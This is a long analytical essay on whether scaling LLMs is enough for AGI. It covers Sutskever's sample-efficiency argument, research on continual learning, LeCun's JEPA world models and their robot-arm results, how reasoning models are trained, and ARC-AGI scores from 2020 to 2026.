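Sutskever also conceded that anything a model can learn with a value function, it can learn without one, "just more slowly". By his account, a value function would improve algorithmic efficiency, with much the same effect as extra chips, and couldn't be all that is missing.

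### The words a person meets by age 18

How large is the difference in sample efficiency? The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on as much text as a child encounters, use an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year. By age 18 that makes 36 to 126 million words. Someone who also reads for an hour a day for ten years, at 250 words a minute, adds about 55 million, for a maximum of roughly 180 million words. At four tokens for every three words, this is 240 million tokens. Compared with Llama 3.1:

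15.6 trillion tokens ÷ 240 million tokens = 65,000

At the low end of the range, with no reading, the ratio is 325,000.

These ratios overstate how much better people are at learning. Llama 3.1 learned several languages, programming, and much more law and medicine than most 18-year-olds know. A fair comparison would count only the text that a model needs to learn what an 18-year-old knows. BabyLM comes closer to that, at least for grammar. The model that won its first contest, in 2023, trained on 100 million words and did better on the contest's language tests than a model trained on trillions. But the small models that do well in BabyLM can't hold down a job or plan a holiday, which many 18-year-olds can do.

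People also learn from more than words. A child sees the dog that a parent is talking about, can pull its tail, and can ask questions when confused. A model has to learn what dogs are like from people's descriptions. Still, visual data can't be the whole explanation, because children born blind also learn to talk.

### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Comparing the words a person encounters in a lifetime with all the text in a model's training run may overstate how much worse the model generalises, because evolution could have done the equivalent of pretraining for people.

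Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared people for sight, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. This would help explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But he argues that language, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, so if people still learn them quickly and reliably, people must have "better machine learning, period".

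His argument is strongest for programming, which is less than a century old, and weaker for language, which people have used for at least tens of thousands of years. Even programming might draw on much older abilities, such as planning a route or following a sequence of causes.

The size of the genome supports him, though. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and most of it doesn't describe the brain. Kimi K2.6, the Chinese model discussed earlier, takes up 500 gigabytes. Evolution therefore cannot have passed on anything like the stored knowledge of a pretrained model. It could have passed on a good learning method and a good value function, which take far less space to describe, and these are close to what Sutskever says AI lacks. The evolutionary reply is therefore more an explanation of people's advantage than a reason to doubt it.

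Sutskever also raised the possibility that individual neurons do more computing than researchers think. If so, people may learn well partly because they use more computing than models do, and better hardware would be part of the answer.

### Do larger models need fewer examples?

A second reply is that the problem shrinks as models grow. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that larger language models reach the same loss with less text. The Chinchilla researchers later fitted a formula that gives the size of this effect:

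**L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28**

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, so its size term is 0.08 and its data term is 0.16. An infinitely large network would have a size term of zero, so it could reach Chinchilla's loss with a data term of about 0.25, which takes 320 billion tokens.

So even a network of unlimited size would reduce the text needed by a factor of only 4.4, or about 7 with constants that Epoch AI re-estimated in 2024. Both are far below a factor of 65,000. This suggests that making today's networks bigger won't close the gap in pretraining. The formula doesn't rule out a better method, because it describes one family of transformers trained in one way.

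Size helps more with learning from a prompt. A large model can pick up a new format or an invented word from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 showed that larger models gained more from such examples. Models can learn this way about as quickly as people, but they lose what they learned when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it.

### Why models stop learning after training

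*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes that providers update their models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. The parameters stay fixed between updates, whereas a person who starts a new job gets better at it every week. Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills without losing the old ones.

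Sutskever thinks the ability to learn is central. He said a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning instead. He imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. Patel added that thousands of copies could learn different jobs at the same time and combine what they learned, which people can't do.

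The main obstacle to continually training a model on each day's conversations is catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters store many different things, so an update that reduces the error on new material can increase the error on old material. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, describe the ideal as keeping the total error low across every task so far, even though the earlier data is no longer fully available.

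O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (July 2026) tested the simplest version of the problem in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught a small model, Qwen3-4B, twenty invented facts one after another, training it only on the new fact each time. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the twentieth fact, they asked the model about the first nineteen. Some questions required it to use a fact, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid with liquid nitrogen in it.

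| How the researchers taught each fact | Correct answers about the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| Repeating one statement in two formats | 1% |
| Distillation from answers written by the teacher | 13% |
| Distillation from the model's own answers | 27–31% |
| Direct training on 24 varied examples | 46% |

In the distillation rows, the teacher is a copy of the model with the new fact in its prompt, and the student learns to respond as the teacher does, but without seeing the fact. The student forgets less when it writes its own answers and the teacher corrects them token by token, probably because this changes the student's behaviour less. For comparison, the original model got 91% right with the fact in its prompt, but the grading was more lenient.

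How well the model remembered a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught the facts that came after it. The model correctly answered 8–9% of questions about the original fact when they taught ten later facts by repetition, and 44–48% when they taught the later facts with varied examples. How they had taught the original fact made no clear difference.

The forgotten facts had not entirely disappeared. In 54 cases where the model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact, it still gave the correct statement a higher probability than before it had learned the fact, and typically kept 69% of the original increase. Much of the forgetting was therefore a failure to use stored knowledge, which is more encouraging than erasure. Hou and colleagues cite a similar finding that part of the loss in fine-tuned models is recoverable, and that freezing the lower layers largely prevents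 the loss. Even so, the model trained with the best method lost more than half of the answers after only twenty facts, and a new employee has to learn far more than that.

### What researchers have tried

The most established remedy is to mix some of the old training data with the new. Hou and colleagues report that this, combined with a careful restart of the learning rate, let models of up to 10 billion parameters learn from large new collections of text with almost no loss of performance on the old. The method suits a company that updates its model every few months and still has the original data, but it doesn't let a model learn from one afternoon's work.

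Other researchers limit which parameters can change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that the model used much more for a new fact than for ordinary text. Its score on general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they updated the whole network to learn the same facts and 71% with a common method that trains a small add-on. O'Neill and colleagues reduced the overlap between updates for different facts by separating them geometrically. But the model answered 47% of the harder questions correctly with this method and 44% without it, a difference too small to matter.

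Test-time training goes further by letting a model change some of its parameters, or a compact internal memory, while it reads. This could help with very long documents. To count as continual learning, the changes must last beyond the current task, and then forgetting becomes a problem again.

The approach closest to everyday use doesn't change the model's parameters. Developers give the model a store of notes that it can read and edit, or a library of small programs that it has written and can reuse. Hou and colleagues see a broad shift from changing the model to changing the system around it. A note can't interfere with the model's other knowledge, and people can read and correct it. But the model has to find the right note when it needs it, and everything it reads takes up memory on the chip. Notes work well for facts, such as a company's rules for naming files. It is less clear that they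 can convey judgement, which experienced people often have trouble putting into words.

Whether models need to learn as people do depends on the job. People have to learn at work partly because they start out knowing little, whereas a model has already been trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. In 2026 models proved some of the best-known open conjectures in mathematics without learning as people do. This is consistent with Sutskever's argument, since he expected companies to earn "stupendous" revenue even if their approach stalled. AI can therefore be very useful without human-like learning, though such learning may still be necessary for work in which the important knowledge is local, changes often and isn't written down.

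### How widely others share the view

Sutskever thinks pretraining was a real breakthrough that has limits. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, is more critical. In September 2025 he argued on the same podcast that LLMs are a dead end. He said that they learn to predict what a person would say but not what will happen in the world, and that they have no goal by which to judge whether an answer turned out well. He wants systems that learn continually from their own experience, with no separate training phase.

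Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is more favourable to scaling. In December 2025 he said that developers must push it to the maximum, because it will be at least a key part of AGI and could be all of it. But he guessed that one or two more big breakthroughs would be needed. He has named continual learning, memory and long-term planning among the weaknesses of current systems.

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The 475 respondents were mostly academics, who may know less about the newest models than company researchers but also have a smaller financial stake in the answer. The question was about AGI, so those 76% may still have expected progress to continue.

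Researchers were still describing the same gap in the second half of 2026. O'Neill and colleagues call continual learning a "long-standing capability gap between LLMs and humans". Hou and colleagues wrote in August that the path to AGI requires systems that keep improving after deployment, as well as stronger fixed models. Both groups study continual learning, so they have reason to consider it important, but O'Neill and colleagues' results show that the methods they tested still needed much improvement.

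### Safe Superintelligence since 2024

Sutskever's company, SSI, has published no evidence for his argument. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) found no model, product or paper from SSI as of 25 November 2026, more than two years after the company began. One of its three founders, Daniel Gross, left in June 2025, according to SSI's *Updates* (2025). By then Meta had tried to buy the company, which investors valued at $32 billion.

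In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and said it had first seen the company's "closely guarded research". eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) puts the reported amount at $5 billion. That would bring the total raised to about $8 billion by FutureSearch's count, while SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts it at more than $7 billion. The investment is some evidence that the research impressed informed outsiders, but NVIDIA also had another reason to invest, because it sells the chips that SSI will use.

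In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that an SSI investor, Gavin Baker, expected the company's first model within days. Unnamed experts told the newspaper that the model could update its parameters while reading a document, apparently without losing earlier knowledge. SSI did not comment, and no model appeared. FutureSearch estimates a 40% chance that SSI will still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

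In the interview, Sutskever argued that research doesn't require the largest computers. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel asked how SSI would recognise the next transformer among fifty ideas without its rivals' computing power, since the transformer had won people over by working at larger and larger scales. Sutskever answered that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and everyone else. Eight months later he said the company had research "worthy of scaling up" and agreed to the NVIDIA deal, which would increase its computing power about tenfold.

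## Yann LeCun's argument for world models

Yann LeCun agrees with Sutskever that bigger language models will not be enough, but he thinks the problem is what they learn to predict. LeCun developed the type of network that AlexNet used, then spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He left to found AMI Labs, which builds world models. These systems predict how their surroundings will change, including in response to their own actions. The company has reportedly raised $1 billion.

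### Why video is harder than text

Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun, speaking at a conference in Paris in July, said LLMs are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but will not lead to real intelligence. He argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

LeCun made this argument again in Seoul in October. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, quotes him as saying that no robot can do what a 10-year-old does without any training, and that no car is fully autonomous, although any teenager can learn to drive "in a few hours of practice". He concluded that understanding language "turns out to be easy", unlike understanding the real world.

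He attributes this to the form of the data. Text is a sequence of discrete symbols, and an LLM typically has only about 100,000 possible tokens to choose from. Nobody could list every possible next frame of a video in the same way. Even a small colour frame of 256 × 256 pixels consists of about 197,000 numbers, many of which depend on details that no one could predict. In a statement reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), AMI describes real-world data as "continuous, high-dimensional, and noisy" and says that generative models, which try to produce the data itself, do not work well on it.

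LeCun makes an exception for code and mathematics, where sequences are more predictable. He said in Seoul that outside those fields, current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he contrasted AI that proves theorems with robots that struggle with household chores. Hans Moravec described the same pattern in 1988, writing that it was easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old.

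### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

In 2022 LeCun proposed a design called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A robot that uses it chooses its movements in three steps:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the camera image into a summary, a set of numbers that describes the scene.
2. A predictor takes this summary and a possible action, such as moving the gripper 5 cm to the left, and outputs the summary it expects afterwards. The program can feed that output back in to look several actions ahead.
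3. A planner tries many sequences of actions on the predictor and picks the one that ends closest to the goal. The user usually supplies the goal as a photograph, which the encoder also turns into a summary.

The planner looks for the actions with the smallest mismatch:

**mismatch = | predictor(current summary, actions) − encoder(goal image) |**

The bars mean the program adds up the differences between the two sets of numbers. The robot carries out only the first action, takes a new picture and plans again, so it can correct earlier mistakes.

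LeCun also presents this as a safety advantage. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him as saying that when JEPA systems are given goals, "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". This is too strong, because the planner minimises a predicted mismatch with the goal and can choose a bad action when the prediction is wrong. It may also knock over a vase if the measure of mismatch gives the vase little weight.

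### Why it predicts summaries instead of pixels

Suppose a leaf is equally likely to blow left or right, and a pixel will be dark (0) in one case and bright (100) in the other. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict 50, a grey that never occurs. Over a whole image, such averages produce a blur. Modern video generators avoid the blur by generating one possible future in full, but they then use much of their computation on details such as how leaves move.

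Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) explain in *V-JEPA 2* that a JEPA concentrates on predictable parts of a scene, such as the path of a moving object, and ignores details such as the position of each blade of grass. Its summary of a scene can still be large. In their robot model, each frame's summary has 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, or about 360,000, which is more than the image itself has. It is still a summary because training doesn't require it to preserve every detail.

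However, predictable details are not always the ones a task needs. A robot that picks up a cup must know the rim's position to within about a centimetre, and an encoder that has learned to describe scenes in general may record that position too imprecisely.

### Representational collapse

During training, a JEPA's encoder can learn to output the same numbers for every image. The predictor can then forecast the next summary perfectly, but the summaries are useless. Researchers call this representational collapse. A pixel predictor can't achieve perfect predictions this way, because its target is the real next image, which the network can't change.

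V-JEPA 2 prevents collapse by keeping two copies of the encoder. One copy summarises a video with parts hidden, and the predictor uses that summary to forecast the summaries of the hidden parts. The other copy sees the whole video and supplies the correct answers. Training adjusts only the first copy and the predictor, while the second copy's parameters slowly follow those of the first. The network therefore can't reduce its error by moving the answers towards its predictions. This works in practice, but *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, calls existing methods fragile.

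Their alternative adds a penalty to the training error. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), which uses the same method, gives the rule in this form:

**loss = (predicted next summary − actual next summary)² + λ × R**

R measures how far the summaries of many images are from a bell-curve distribution, and λ sets the weight of R. An encoder that gives every image the same summary has a prediction error of zero but a large R. Penalizing R pushes the encoder to give different scenes different summaries, and the prediction error discourages it from using unpredictable details to do so. The resulting model, LeWorldModel, has only 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks and is competitive with them on simple simulated tasks.

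### V-JEPA 2

Assran and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on 22 million videos totaling more than a million hours. The videos don't record anyone's intended actions, so the encoder could learn what usually happens but not what a particular command to a robot would do.

For that, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The recordings included failed attempts and carried no labels for the task. The team then used the model on arms of the same type in two laboratories that did not appear in the data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Each figure averages ten attempts in each laboratory:

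| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

This is a good result for 62 hours of robot data, but the researchers helped the robot. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave it photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final one. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well. With only 20 attempts per task, a measured success rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 94%.

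The arm was also slow. To choose each action, the planner tested 800 candidates, kept the best, generated similar ones, and repeated this ten times. That took 16 seconds on one gaming GPU, so the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task needed almost five minutes of planning.

The team ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, an NVIDIA model that generates video, after training it further on the robot data. Cosmos took four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2, and it never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 was about 150 times faster per candidate. This supports LeCun's case for predicting summaries, though part of the difference comes from the size of Cosmos, which has 7 billion parameters.

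### Results from 2026

Without the intermediate photographs, V-JEPA 2's planner fails completely at pick-and-place. To move a cup, the arm must first go to the cup, which may take it away from its position in the goal image. A planner that predicts only a few steps ahead rejects that move because it increases the mismatch with the goal image. Planning further ahead takes more computation, because the number of possible action sequences multiplies with every step, and is less accurate, because prediction errors accumulate.

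*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta and several universities, solves this with two predictors. One predicts the effect of long chunks of movement, and its planner picks an intermediate summary to aim for. The other works out the small movements that lead there. If a task takes 12 steps with ten options at each, there are 10¹² possible sequences. Dividing it into four chunks with ten options each, and each chunk into three steps, leaves 10⁴ + 4 × 10³, or 14,000. The real planners sample options instead of checking them all, but they benefit in the same way. Given a single goal image, the arm moved a cup in 70% of attempts and a box in 60%, compared with 0% for the ordinary planner. Most of the remaining failures were depth errors or near misses, which suggests that the coarse plan had lost details the gripper needed.

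Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tested whether more computing helps. They trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. The prediction error followed a scaling law that they fitted to the smaller models and that then correctly forecast the error of the two largest. In simulation, abilities appeared in a regular order as training compute grew:

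| Ability | Training compute at which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a position | about 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Moving while holding an object | about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Reaching around an obstacle | about 10²¹ FLOP |
| Pushing an object towards a target | about 10²² FLOP |

World models, LeCun's alternative to scaling, also improve with scale. The largest run used 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, around a thousandth of a recent frontier LLM's training compute, so there is room to add much more. But with more compute, the models got steadily better at reaching around an obstacle only after the team trained them to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. The error was also approaching the minimum that the scaling law predicts for this data and method, so better data or methods may matter more than another large increase in compute.

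Other groups have tried to remove the need for goal photographs and to speed up planning. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, replace the mismatch with an estimate of how likely each action is, given the goal. This takes one pass through the network per candidate and also works with written instructions. Their robot arm completed 85 of 100 trials when given a goal image, compared with 60 using the usual mismatch. With typed instructions, it completed 94. According to NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026), LeCun and colleagues at New York University have also developed a world model that adapts while planning, for example when an object is lighter than expected.

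AMI Labs employs researchers in this field but has published few results of its own. Its vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, worked on V-JEPA 2. In September he said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

### How much a child has seen

LeCun has estimated in talks that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with some 2 million nerve fibres from the eyes each carrying about one byte a second:

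16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens, at four bytes per token, come to about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the same amount of data as the child has received. LeCun's argument must therefore depend on the kind of data and how much a child learns from it.

V-JEPA 2 makes LeCun's comparison harder to defend. It trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, but it had trouble grasping a box. The video had low resolution, and the model could not touch anything or choose where to look, but it should still have done better if watching were enough. Children also act all day, which robots have had little chance to do. RoboJEPA's 23 public datasets contain 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions, whereas a 10-year-old has been awake for about 50,000 hours.

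Household robots may fail because they have had too little practice, or because their hands and sense of touch are too crude, whatever kind of network controls them. LeCun is right that robots can't match a 10-year-old, but that alone doesn't show that the design of their neural networks is the cause.

### Cars without drivers

LeCun's example of driving sets the standard at level 5, the highest level of automation on a scale that starts at 0. A level 5 car could go anywhere a person could drive, in any conditions, and none exists. A level 4 car needs no driver but works only in certain areas. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has offered the public level 4 rides since 2020. In December 2025 it said that its software includes a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. The cars also rely on laser scanners and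 on networks that predict what other road users will do. Useful driverless cars therefore did not have to wait for JEPA. But Waymo's cars aren't evidence that an LLM could drive alone, and a network that predicts what other road users will do is a kind of world model.

The teenager is better evidence about the speed of learning. Google began the project in 2009, so its cars needed 11 years to reach that service, while a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. But the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. Even then, US drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. LeCun would say that the 16 years gave the teenager a world model. That is plausible, but the example doesn't show that a machine has to acquire one by predicting summaries.

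### Robots built on language and vision models

Vision-language-action models are the most direct challenge to LeCun's argument. Their developers start with a network trained on images and text, then train it further on robot recordings until it outputs movements. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running one such model, π0.5, had cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data.

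Two of the 2026 papers compared π0.5 and an earlier model, π0-FAST, with a JEPA planner on the same type of arm. The first two rows come from the paper on hierarchical planning and the others from Zholus and colleagues:

| Task | JEPA planner | π0.5 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place a cup | 70% | 68% | 52% |
| Pick and place a box | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| Grasp an object | 67% | 5% | 22% |
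| Lift an object | 50% | 0% | 12% |
| Pick and place | 27% | 53% | 40% |

Neither approach clearly wins. The JEPA planners received a photograph of the result, which shows exactly where the object should go, while the π models received a written instruction, so Zholus and colleagues describe the π results as context rather than a direct comparison. They suspect that the π models failed at lifting partly because the word "lift" is rare in the robot data, a problem that a photograph avoids. But the hierarchical planner trained on only about 130 hours of robot data, roughly 1/77 of what the π models had. If it can also handle harder tasks with so much less data, that would be good evidence for LeCun, since robot data is scarce. The developers of the JEPA planners ran both tests themselves, and neither test included a task as long as cleaning a room.

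### Two separate claims

LeCun argues both that LLMs cannot do certain things and that JEPA can, and either could be true without the other.

Some of LeCun's earlier claims about LLMs were wrong. In 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots soon answered such questions correctly. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, replies that current systems beat most people on most problems that can be solved on paper. LeCun can accept much of this, since he grants that AI proves theorems. But accepting it makes his claim narrower than the phrase "real intelligence" suggests, because problems on paper include much of science, law and engineering.

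LeCun's remaining claim is about physical action, and the success of π0.5 weakens it. A network first trained on text and images can learn to control an arm, so such training is not a dead end for robotics. LeCun could reply that the network learned the important part from the robot recordings. That is a fair defence of the view that text alone is not enough, but few robotics companies would disagree.

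The claim that generative models don't work on video also looks weaker now. In September 2026 World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced a generative model that produces up to a minute of high-resolution video while keeping the scene consistent in three dimensions. The company reports that the model improves with more training compute. A convincing video doesn't prove that a robot could use the model to plan, and the test with Cosmos suggests that planning this way was very slow in 2025. But if LLMs turn out to be unsuitable for robots, generative video models are a possible replacement, as well as JEPA.

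The evidence for JEPA itself is promising but limited to short tasks, mostly with one robot arm at a table. Four years after LeCun proposed the design, its best results are similar to its competitors' but took less robot data to achieve. AlexNet, by contrast, clearly beat its rivals in a public contest.

Researchers are already combining the two approaches. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes one system that uses JEPA summaries as the visual input to a vision-language-action model, and another that trains such a model to forecast future summaries. In *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, 김 (2026) reports that Quentin Garrido, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and is now at AMI, proposed a further combination in October. A vision-language-action model would quickly suggest several movements, and a world model would predict the result of each before the robot moved. Garrido said that using the predictions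 in real tasks now matters more than making them slightly better.

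## Reasoning models on ARC-AGI and open mathematical problems

LeCun exempts mathematics and code from his criticism of language models, and AI made some of its most striking advances of 2026 in those two fields, mostly through reasoning models. These models also solved a series of puzzles that François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, began designing in 2019 to defeat systems that rely on more data and computing power. The puzzles and the mathematics are the strongest test so far of the claim that today's networks lack intelligence rather than computing power.

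### How developers train a reasoning model

Developers start with a pretrained model and a large collection of problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with a known result or coding tasks with automatic tests. Training repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A checking program scores each attempt, usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
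3. The training program gives every token in an attempt the same credit, the attempt's score minus the group's average, and adjusts the parameters to make tokens with positive credit more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success gets a credit of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works only on problems that the model can already solve sometimes. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 would contain a success only 0.16% of the time.

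A model can learn to reason without being shown how. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained in roughly this way from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, without any worked solutions. During training, its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its attempts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and abandon approaches that were failing. These habits became more common because attempts that contained them succeeded more often.

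### Why longer thinking raises accuracy

An LLM does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is, and its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence. If it writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers, it does 10,000 times as much computation, and each token can build on results already written down, as when people do long multiplication on paper.

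Checking for errors matters as much as reasoning for longer, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 300 steps without an error only 5% of the time. If it also corrects nine in ten of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 99.9% per step and it succeeds 74% of the time.

A model can also make several attempts at a problem. If it solves the problem in 20% of attempts and can recognise a correct solution, it has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. If it can't recognise one, a majority vote often helps, because correct attempts agree with each other while wrong ones tend to differ. Voting over 64 attempts raised R1-Zero's AIME accuracy from 71.0% to 86.7%. But extra thinking doesn't help if the model never comes up with the right idea, or if nothing distinguishes that idea from the wrong ones.

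### Puzzles designed to resist scaling

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge and experience it starts with. His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles, each with a different rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The rules involve only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple shapes.

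In one of the public ARC-AGI puzzles, the first grid of each pair shows green lines on a black background. The second is the same, except that the black squares completely enclosed by green lines have turned yellow. Most people see the rule almost at once. A program gains little from having memorised a million other rules, and it has to get every square of the answer right.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same format with rules that combine several steps or depend on context. Each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player must explore to learn what the controls do, infer the goal and then plan how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the series' aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI" and describes the switch to games as the first major change of format.

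The scoring also changed. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline. A very low score can therefore mean either that the model failed levels or that it needed many more actions than the baseline to finish them.

### The scores from 2020 to 2026

| Test | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
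| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, preview version | December 2024 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computing |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | best frontier models | March 2026 | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one |

All the models named in the table are OpenAI's. The first three rows come from Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and o3's 3% comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) by Chollet and colleagues. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) gives the November figures, which the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach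 100% on the third test and that users were still reporting faults.

Over four years, larger language models raised the score on the first ARC-AGI test by five points. The preview of o3, an early reasoning model, then reached 75.7%. OpenAI had trained it on public ARC puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The model needed 172 times as much computing to gain another 12 points on the same puzzles, reaching 87.5%.

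Then o3 scored 3% on the second ARC-AGI test. If reasoning models had generalised as well as people, their scores should not have fallen almost to zero on a new set of puzzles, since people could solve both sets. Scores fell almost to zero again on the third test in March 2026, although its new scoring method exaggerated the drop. These falls are good evidence for Sutskever's view that models generalise worse than people.

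Later models closed each gap, however, and closed the second one faster. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, noted that language models scored over 90% on many parts of a broad knowledge test but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, and inferred that wide knowledge and flexible reasoning are separate challenges. By November the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 95.8%. Developers may well have trained on similar puzzles in the meantime. That would explain part of the rise, but the test puzzles were hidden and each had its own rule.

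Much smaller systems improved as well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the foundation's 2026 contest scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The winning programs can run offline, so solving a new puzzle no longer takes a frontier model, though their designers may have used larger models to generate training puzzles.

### What the adapted setup changes

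The software around a model, often called a harness, determines which tools the model can use and what information it keeps between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. The standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, OpenAI's adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

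| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. In games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

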